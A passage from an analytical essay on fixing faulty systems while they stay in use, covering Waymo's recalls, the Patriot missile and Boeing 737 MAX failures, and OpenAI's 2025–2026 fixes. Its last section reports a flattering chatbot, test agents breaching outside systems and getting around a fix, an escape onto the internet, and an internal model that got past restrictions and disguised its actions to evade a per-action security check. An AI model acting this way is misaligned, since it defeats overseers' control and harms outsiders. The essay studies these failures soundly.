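The violations after 17 November are better evidence. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) identifies the one on 1 December as the 20th. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24. Federal investigators mention another on 14 January. At least six violations therefore happened in Austin in the two months after Waymo updated every car.

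Judging whether the patch helped requires comparing that number with the violations expected without it. The district had been recording an average of 1.5 violations a week. If its schools closed for about three weeks over Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, that rate would have produced about eight violations between 17 November and 14 January. With eight expected, chance alone would produce six or fewer about three times in ten. The Austin numbers are compatible with a 70% improvement and also with no improvement. If Waymo had more cars in Austin by January, the count could also understate any improvement.

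NHTSA has identified a larger set of incidents. On 6 November 2026 it opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of those incidents came after 17 November 2025. The total is hidden in the public version of the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't mean the cars got worse, since the two periods may differ in length. If NHTSA had found 25 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 35 in the next 18 weeks, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about 30%. Waymo's weekly mileage also doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Still, the remedy was supposed to stop this behaviour, so a 30% reduction would hardly be adequate.

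The best measure of exposure is the number of times a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the software version in each incident and the results of every relevant test and simulation. With those answers, the agency could calculate how often each version failed per encounter.

### Violations that the August release cannot explain

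Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that happened before the 20 August release must have had another cause. Waymo's engineers were investigating *increased* rates of such events, which implies the cars had sometimes passed stopped school buses before.

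Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the August fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven of the district's violations were not among the 12. Some of these may have happened before the August release was widely installed, and Waymo may not have received a citation for every violation. Others may have had a cause that the hotfix didn't address.

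One failure that probably falls into that last group happened on the morning of 12 January 2026, as an empty Waymo approached a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus had stopped on the other side of the road with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a detailed account of what happened next, based on video.

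The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, where a person can answer without driving the car. A fourth car went by while the Waymo waited. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

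This time the car stopped correctly and waited for an answer, but a person wrongly told it that there was nothing to wait for. On a bus camera, this looks much the same as the September failures. The November hotfix changed how the car weighed waiting for a bus against getting out of the way, so it couldn't protect children from this kind of human error.

Better training or a clearer view of the scene might help the assistant. Waymo could also require a second opinion before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus. All of these slow the car down, and a robotaxi that waits too long behind a bus with broken lights is also a problem. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board hasn't yet determined the probable cause or explained why the assistant gave that answer.

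A third possible cause is that the cars couldn't always recognise the buses' signals. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses from different manufacturers and a car park for four hours of tests, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said the tests were to collect data on light patterns and conditions, which suggests that it wasn't confident the cars could always recognise the signals. On 19 December, a Waymo appeared to slow down without stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026). A failure to recognise the signals could explain that. The August fault also affected cars that were still slowing down, so it could be the cause instead if the hotfix hadn't fully removed it.

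Judging the patch depends on knowing what caused the later violations. If the hotfix removed the fault it targeted, and the later violations came from poor recognition and human error, then Waymo's repair was good but its diagnosis was incomplete. If the same fault kept recurring, the repair failed. NHTSA's query is meant to establish which happened.

### Checking a patch before every car has it

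Waymo told NHTSA that the hotfix had passed validation, but the recall report doesn't describe the tests. Engineers generally have four ways to check such a patch, and the school bus fault shows what each can miss.

**Replay** means running the new software on recordings of earlier failures. For the 22 September event, engineers would feed the car's sensor data to the patched version and check that it chose to wait. Replay is fast and uses data from real lights, buses and traffic. But the original car drove on, so from that moment the recording shows the view from a moving car, and engineers can't tell from it whether the patched car would have kept waiting for another 40 seconds.

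**Simulation** avoids this problem by rebuilding the scene in a computer, where the view changes with the car's decisions and other road users can react. Engineers can also create thousands of variations, such as an impatient driver behind the car, a bus half hidden by a lorry, or a bus stopped on the far side of a four-lane road. The results depend on how realistic the simulated lights and drivers are, and on which situations the engineers include. Simulation could have caught the failure of 12 January only if engineers had included a remote assistant who gave the wrong answer.

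**Regression tests** are existing tests that engineers rerun after each change. A test that ended as soon as the car had stopped for a school bus would have missed the August fault, because the car failed while it was waiting. After the hotfix, a good set of tests would need at least one scene where the car has to stay stopped for a school bus and one where it has to move out of a fire engine's way. A patch that passed the first by making the car less likely to move could fail the second.

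**Staged rollout** means installing the patch on a few cars first and watching them. This works well if a new fault shows up often. For example, if the patched cars brake sharply several times a day for no reason, engineers will notice before the rest of the fleet has the patch.

Testing a patch on part of the fleet first works poorly for failures as rare as these. If Waymo had put the hotfix on a tenth of its Austin cars for the 12 days of the rollout and the patch did nothing, those cars would have averaged about 0.26 violations at the district's rate, with a 77% chance of none. By the rule of three, showing that the patch helped would take 20 weeks without a violation, long enough for those cars to have committed about three at the old rate. With five times as many violations across all its cities, Waymo would still need four weeks.

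Engineers can shorten the wait by measuring something more frequent than a violation. They could count how often a waiting car starts to creep forward, or run the new version in the background on cars the old version is driving and record where their decisions differ. A thousand encounters in which the software never came close to moving would be much more informative than a few weeks without a citation.

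It is hard to know when to stop testing, because these methods can show that a patch works in the situations engineers have recorded or imagined, but not how many other situations lead to the same failure. Waiting also carries a risk. During each week that Waymo spent on validation in the autumn of 2025, unpatched cars would meet school buses unless the company kept them away. The Austin district had asked Waymo to do that for about eight hours of each school day. Waymo could have agreed until it had evidence that the patch worked, or offered a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets on bus routes.

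### Flooded roads and freeway construction zones

Waymo did restrict its cars in two other cases in 2026. Both recalls cover software going back to March 2022, so neither case involved a regression from a recent release.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles on 6 May while still developing a permanent remedy, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA (2026) told the company to amend the report once it could describe the remedy.

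The restriction was quick to put in place, but it depended on predicting where floods would be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that later in the spring, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

The construction-zone case involved more rounds of failure and repair. In Phoenix, one Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven of its cars drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such trip in May, told CBS News that the car sped up in the construction zone while police pursued it, and that he thought he was going to die.

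Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the incidents in May: the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second resembles the school bus fault, in which a reasonable aim overrode a more important one. The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo started installing it on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all 3,871 vehicles by 29 June.

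On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company said nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and there had been no collisions.

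| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected software | August to November 2025 | From March 2022 | From March 2022 |
| First restriction | None | Same day as the San Antonio incident | The day after the five April incidents |
| What happened next | At least six violations in Austin within two months of the fix | More cars entered flooded streets | Seven cars entered a closed lane in May |
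| Software remedy | November 2025 | In development in May 2026 | June 2026 |
| After the remedy | NHTSA recall query | – | Three cars entered a construction zone in November |

The construction-zone failures came in groups of five, seven and three because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas a human driver's error is usually limited to one car. This grouping also makes a period without failures less reassuring. About 19 weeks passed between Waymo's return to freeways and the incident near Burlingame. If each group counts as a single event, 19 weeks without an event could rule out only rates higher than about one every six weeks. Waymo also expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so its cars may have encountered closures unlike the ones engineers had used to test the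 remedy.

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

After the construction-zone recall in June, Philip Koopman accused Waymo of three failed quick fixes. He and Wagner had earlier argued for investigating every incident after release. *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* argues that each time, the company kept driving after a fix it said had handled the problem, and more incidents followed. Koopman thinks Waymo should have considered standing down after the first construction-zone incident, on 11 April, instead of waiting for five more. He also notes that each recall came only after prominent news stories, though he concedes that this doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls.

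Koopman's criticism fits the construction-zone case well. The April measures dealt mainly with closures planned in advance, and the cars then failed at a closure marked by cones. His criticism also fits the school bus case, though less well, because at least one later violation involved a human error that the fix was never meant to prevent. The November 2026 incidents go beyond what he described in June, because they happened after Waymo had installed the full software remedy, which was no longer a quick fix.

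Koopman also asks how many other quick fixes Waymo has made that never reached the news. Three failures in ten fixes would mean Waymo's process is poor, while three in 300 would mean it is very good and the public has heard only about the failures. Waymo could settle this by publishing a list of its safety-related patches with the number of later incidents for each.

He also asks whether a move to end-to-end machine learning has made repairs harder. Engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor data into driving decisions, so there may be no separate rule to correct. In Waymo's account of the school bus fault, a prediction method fed into an older rule, which suggests that its software still had distinct parts in 2025. But engineers still missed how two of those parts would interact.

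Waymo generally replies that problems like these are rare and that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. In June, it responded to CNN's reporting on robotaxi incidents by saying that the incidents were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product director, told ABC News' Good Morning America that people shouldn't expect perfection and that learning from each situation is what matters. In response to the Austin violations, the company also cited its record of 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

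That record leaves out cars that pass a stop arm without hitting anyone, so Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around school buses needs its own comparison. Austin's cameras had recorded more than 7,000 violations by vehicles of all kinds by mid-January, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of them. That is better than average only if Waymo's cars made up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and Waymo hasn't disclosed that share. On East Oltorf Street, humans drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

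Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who got a citation in the autumn term didn't get a second one, while Waymo kept getting them. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its many cars meet far more school buses than one person does. But supporters of deploy-and-patch claim that one correction improves every car at once, and that advantage is hard to find in the first two months in Austin.

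Waymo's strongest evidence came in November 2026, when it told Reuters that it had received no citations around school buses since March, as The Straits Times reported. Schools in Austin were open for roughly 20 weeks of that period, and every bus in the district carries cameras. If the cars had committed even one violation a week, Waymo would almost certainly have received a citation. Unless Waymo reduced its driving around school buses or the district changed how it issues citations, the cars have probably improved a great deal.

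This doesn't show that the November hotfix worked, because the violations continued for months after it. One or more later changes probably made the difference, but Waymo hasn't explained which. Citation records are also weak evidence about cities whose buses have no cameras.

Waymo has argued that recall rules should take more account of software that changes continuously, according to Wilson. Waymo has a point, since a recall can look like paperwork when every car already has the fix and owners don't have to do anything. But this recall required Waymo to name the fault, the affected versions and the date by which every car had the remedy. NHTSA could then check the later incidents against that date, and found that most of them happened after it.

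## The Patriot missile and the Boeing 737 MAX: deaths before the fix arrived

The US Army produced a patch for a fault in its Patriot missile defence system, but nine days later, before the patch arrived, the fault let a missile through and 28 soldiers died. Boeing was rewriting software on its 737 MAX when a second crash killed 157 people. The engineers in both cases knew roughly what was wrong, unlike those on the Therac-25, who had pursued the wrong cause. Both systems stayed in use while the patches were being prepared or delivered.

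### How a rounding error moved the Patriot's search area

A Patriot battery tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and fires its own missiles to destroy them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people. The attack also wounded 97, and the Army fired no Patriots at the Scud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

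The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 mph. It expected crews to run the system for a few hours before moving it. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in one place and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 mph.

When the radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and checks only that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time puts the range gate in the wrong place.

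The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To convert the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by one tenth. Binary numbers can't express one tenth exactly, just as decimals can't express one third. The computer stored the number in 24 bits and dropped the remaining digits, which made it too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error was:

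3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances correspond to a missile somewhat faster than 3,750 mph, but at either speed the shift after 100 hours is more than half a kilometre. The Patriot could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours.

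The rounding error alone should have been harmless, but an incomplete software update made it dangerous, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). The computer tracks a missile using the time between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by the same third of a second, the error disappears when the software subtracts one from the other. While adapting the Patriot to fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but in only some of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The software was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error in the result.

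### From the Israeli report to the patch

The Army learned of the problem from Israel. US commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data. It showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

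Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual, but they confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later, the Patriot Project Office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was being sent.

The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO attributed the delay to the time the Army needed to arrange air and ground transport during a war. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents showing that the tape carrying the correction reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates could be right if the tape then took two days to reach Dhahran.

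The Army needed five days to produce the correction and ten more to get it to the battery. It modified the software six times during the conflict, and installing a new version meant shutting a Patriot down for one to two hours.

### Would restarting have been enough?

The soldiers could have cleared the error without the new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the range gate from shifting by more than about 20%, and the battery would have been out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day. A Scud arriving at a random moment would have had about a 0.3% chance of coming during a restart.

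But the Project Office hadn't told users how long they could safely run a battery, and GAO's account of its message mentions no instruction to restart. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They could have calculated the limit from the Israeli data. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, so after 20 hours it reaches 50%, at which point the system can't track a Scud. When the attack came, the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for over 100 hours, so its crew had last restarted it on about the day of the message, or earlier.

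An order to restart every eight hours would almost certainly have allowed the battery to track the Scud. But it might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### How one faulty sensor pushed the 737 MAX's nose down

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which followed an 18-month investigation, Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s so that airlines wouldn't have to retrain their pilots in simulators. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Democrats produced the report and the Republicans called it "partisan". But much of the report relies on Boeing's own emails and test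 records, which are harder to dismiss.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wings lose lift. When a sensor on the aircraft's nose indicated a steep angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one.

Mechanics had fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia without noticing that its readings were 21 degrees off. MCAS reacted as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down for up to ten seconds at a time. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to use two other switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed on 29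 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had intended every MAX to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the alert on more than 80% of the fleet, including this aircraft. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. A working alert could have warned the crew on the previous flight, which landed safely, and then the aircraft's mechanics.

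### What pilots heard after the first crash

On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on what to do if a faulty sensor caused the nose to pitch down repeatedly. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to follow an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving when it shouldn't.

Neither document named MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of. The FAA had removed the name from its draft and later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

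Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was clearly insufficient. She said that pilots took longer to diagnose an MCAS failure because it looked different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that the FAA should have required training.

The directive left pilots as the main protection against a bad sensor. At a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November, a Boeing official defended this by saying that MCAS and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing found no record of telling the FAA about the test.

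Boeing was also planning to change the software, for instance so that MCAS would activate only once. The official told the union that the changes would take "maybe six weeks-ish". An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed 15 weeks later, on 10 March 2019, after another sensor failure set off MCAS.

### The estimate of 15 more accidents

According to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019), the FAA estimated on 3 December 2018 that the fault would cause 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody corrected it, or about one every three years. The estimate assumed an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

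The FAA used its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the formula, which for MCAS amounts to:

expected fatal accidents = number of sensor failures × chance that a failure causes an accident × chance of dying in that accident

The first term covers the fleet's remaining life, so it depends on how often sensors fail and how much the aircraft will fly. The second term depends mostly on the pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its directive and react within ten seconds.

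If the FAA used the remaining 1% as the chance of an accident, and assumed that nobody would survive one, its estimate implies about 1,540 dangerous sensor failures over the life of the fleet. If 10% of crews reacted too slowly instead of 1%, the same number of failures would cause 154 accidents, ten times as many.

There was already reason to doubt that only 1% of crews would fail to cope. Two crews had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the bad sensor, and one had crashed. If 99% of crews could cope, the chance of a crash in two flights would be only about 2%. However, both crews had flown before the directive, and the FAA was studying the fault only because one had crashed, so their record overstates the risk. The 2012 simulator test also suggested that 1% was too low, but the FAA apparently didn't have it.

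Given the estimate, Boeing clearly had to correct the fault. The FAA's guideline for passenger aircraft calls for action when a fault is likely to cause more than 0.02 fatal accidents over the fleet's life, and the estimate of 15.4 was 770 times that. The FAA had to decide separately whether the MAX could keep flying in the meantime. Its guideline for the period before a correction is a maximum of three expected deaths, but that guideline sets no numerical threshold for grounding an aircraft. The FAA's administrator makes that decision.

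### Calculating the harm before a fix

Anyone deciding whether to leave a faulty system in use can estimate the cost of waiting with a similar calculation:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × harm per failure, added up for each day until the patch is installed

If nothing else changes, taking twice as long to fix a fault doubles the expected harm. If the fleet is growing, each extra day adds more expected harm than the one before. Expected harm keeps adding up until the last affected system has the patch, so each of the ten days the Army spent delivering the patch counts as much as a day spent programming it.

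If 350 MAX aircraft each made four flights a day during the 132 days between the two crashes, they made about 185,000 flights. If each of the eventual 4,800 aircraft made four flights a day for 25 years, they would make about 175 million flights, and the FAA's estimate of 15.4 accidents would equal about 0.09 per million flights.

The MAX's actual record was much worse. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry officials who estimated from unofficial data that the plane had roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights by the time of the grounding. The table shows what each rate would mean over the 132 days, assuming 173 deaths per accident, the average of the two crashes.

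| Accident rate | Expected accidents in 132 days | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 per million flights, from the FAA's estimate | 0.016 | 2.8 |
| 2 per million flights, from the record at grounding | 0.37 | 64 |

In the first row, the expected deaths are just under the FAA's limit of three. These are rough assumptions, not the FAA's calculation, but they show how an official could predict 15 crashes and still let the aircraft fly for a few more months. Most of the predicted accidents lay decades ahead, when the fleet would be far larger.

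The second row relies on hindsight because it includes the Ethiopian crash, and two accidents are too few to measure a rate precisely. But even an official in December 2018 who gave the higher rate a 10% chance of being right, and the lower rate 90%, should have expected about nine deaths, three times the limit. When a failure is severe and its rate is uncertain, an unlikely but much higher rate can account for most of the expected harm.

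The National Academies found that the guidance for the FAA's method compares a single best estimate with the threshold and barely covers the range of uncertainty. They also found that the FAA had only one expert in the method left and hadn't updated its handbook in a decade.

Other judgments besides the estimate help explain why the MAX kept flying. In February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, called the Lion Air crash a "one off" and blamed poor performance by the pilots. He later told the committee's staff that what the FAA had learned about MCAS after the crash did not seriously concern him, because the cockpit's design depended on pilots stepping in. Boeing and the FAA also expected a software change soon, which made the risk look short-lived.

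The FAA told Fox Business that it had taken the first crash seriously, and pointed to its emergency directive. According to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, the agency finished a second risk analysis on 12 March, two days after the Ethiopian crash, and was still collecting satellite data to see whether the two flights had behaved alike. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after many other countries had.

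### Patching in service, restricting or grounding

We can use the same calculation to compare three choices: keep the system in full use until the patch arrives, restrict it, or stop using it. Restricting it lowers the failure rate or the exposure. Stopping its use prevents harm from the fault, but people may then turn to something more dangerous.

Airlines could replace a grounded MAX with another aircraft, which would have been much safer for passengers. Grounding mainly cost money and caused inconvenience. Switching off the Patriots would have left Dhahran with no missile defence, so restarting them regularly was by far the best choice. A robotaxi company is somewhere in between, and can often restrict where its cars drive instead of stopping the fleet, as Waymo did during floods.

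Restricting the MAX would have been harder. The FAA could have allowed only aircraft with a working sensor alert to fly, but that would have grounded more than 80% of the fleet. It could have required pilots to practise an MCAS failure in a simulator first, but in 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 had warned that some airlines lacked the simulators for MAX training. Either rule would have kept much of the fleet on the ground for a while.

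Grounding also prevents deaths when a patch is late. Boeing's six-week fix took two years, and the FAA didn't let the MAX fly again until November 2020, some 20 months after grounding it. If 350 aircraft had kept flying four times a day during those months, the higher rate in the table would have meant 1.7 more accidents and about 300 deaths. Even the lower rate would have meant about 13 deaths, well above the FAA's limit.

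The longer review also produced a more thorough repair. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and only as far as pilots can counteract with the control column. Boeing also made the sensor alert work on every MAX. In January 2020 it reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. Several of these changes protect against more than the failure that caused the two crashes. A patch that only limited MCAS to one activation would have left it dependent on a single sensor.

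### Ding on software and military accidents

The Patriot Project Office did not know how long crews were leaving their systems on. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that such gaps in knowledge often start years before an accident, when the military buys software without hearing enough from the people who will use it. He traces the problem to the "waterfall" model, in which contractors settle the requirements, then design, build and test the software in sequence. Users try it near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive.

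Ding thinks this leads to accidents in three ways. Developers design confusing screens and controls, they miss weaknesses that users could have pointed out, and they leave known problems alone because it is too late to fix them. He puts Dhahran mainly down to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors. He also examines four other cases:

- In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. The ship's display showed altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to work that out themselves. An engineer with combat experience had argued for adding that information during development.
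- In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and locked on to a third. Earlier exercises had already exposed the system's trouble telling friend from foe.
- In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker after its crew lost track of which station was controlling the ship, and ten sailors died. The Navy surveyed crews about the touch-screen controls only afterwards, and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones.
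- During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the Air Force's flight-planning software struggled with the number of flights. Its developers, an Air Force unit called Kessel Run, worked with the people using it and released several fixes within 12 hours. The airlift moved more than 120,000 people.

The Kabul case is the best evidence in the study for deploy-and-patch. Kessel Run had built the software through repeated testing and feedback. Its developers could talk to users directly and try each change on a copy of the software before releasing it. The Patriot office could write a correction quickly, but it had no comparable way to learn how crews used their batteries or to deliver the new software to those crews.

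Ding chose cases that other researchers had explained by complex technology or poor training, so it's harder to dismiss them as hand-picked to support his emphasis on software development. But three accidents and one success can't show how much early feedback reduces the risk. That would require knowing how many waterfall projects had no accidents, and how many projects with constant user feedback had them anyway. His 2003 Patriot case also shows that feedback isn't enough if nobody acts on it.

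Ding is careful not to generalize too far from the Kabul example, which covers a single mission. A failure there might have left an aircraft without a refuelling plane and forced it to land in the wrong country. For nuclear command and control, he thinks it may be unwise to release software continuously before settling its requirements. He warns that users can't foresee every situation either. But the Patriot's long running times weren't hard to foresee. Crews at Dhahran were already leaving their system on for days, and the Project Office could have found that out by asking them.

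## OpenAI's fixes to its chatbot and agents in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of its chatbot within days of releasing it. By the summer of 2026, it was also building agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, and its fixes were working less well. That July, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI had fixed a related weakness a few days earlier, but the agents had found a way around the fix almost as soon as testing resumed.

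Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI gives a new model to a limited group, watches for failures, turns them into new tests and safeguards, then widens access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) repeats OpenAI's argument that tests can't anticipate every behaviour, and adds that the policy requires close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

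### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

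The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

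The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' response. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery, because people often enjoy it and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was helpful or just pleasing.

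OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics look good, give more weight to expert testers, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the company's first statement "relatively thin", welcomed its fuller second one and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

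Deploy-and-patch suited this failure because it was common enough for people to notice within days and OpenAI still had the earlier model. Restoring an old version requires much less new evidence than releasing a corrected one, because people have already used the old version for weeks or months.

The speed of the repair mattered because ChatGPT had so many users, 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a faulty update reached all of them and led one in a million to make a seriously harmful decision, it would hurt 500 people in a week.

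### Failures that happen before release

Most of the agent failures in 2026 happened before customers could use the models. A developer runs a model in four settings, and the safeguards can differ greatly between them.

| Setting | What the developer is doing | Failure at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer use | Providing a product to the public | The flattering chatbot, April 2025 |
| Internal use | Letting its own staff work with an unreleased model | A long-running model that got round restrictions, disclosed in July 2026 |
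| Testing | Measuring what a model can do, sometimes with safeguards off | The breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face in July |
| Training | Rewarding a model for completing practice tasks | Forbidden messages between agents from May 2026, and an escape onto the internet in September |

A policy that begins with deployment can miss models in training or testing, which can harm outsiders if they reach the internet. The risk procedures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models that the company has deployed externally, and only "in some cases internally".

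### The internal model that OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI's post of 20 July 2026 describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, it did things that the company's tests had not revealed.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the task's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used its method in their own work. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI couldn't undo the disclosure by correcting the model.

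In another case, the model disguised its actions to get past a security check that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time could miss what the steps would do together.

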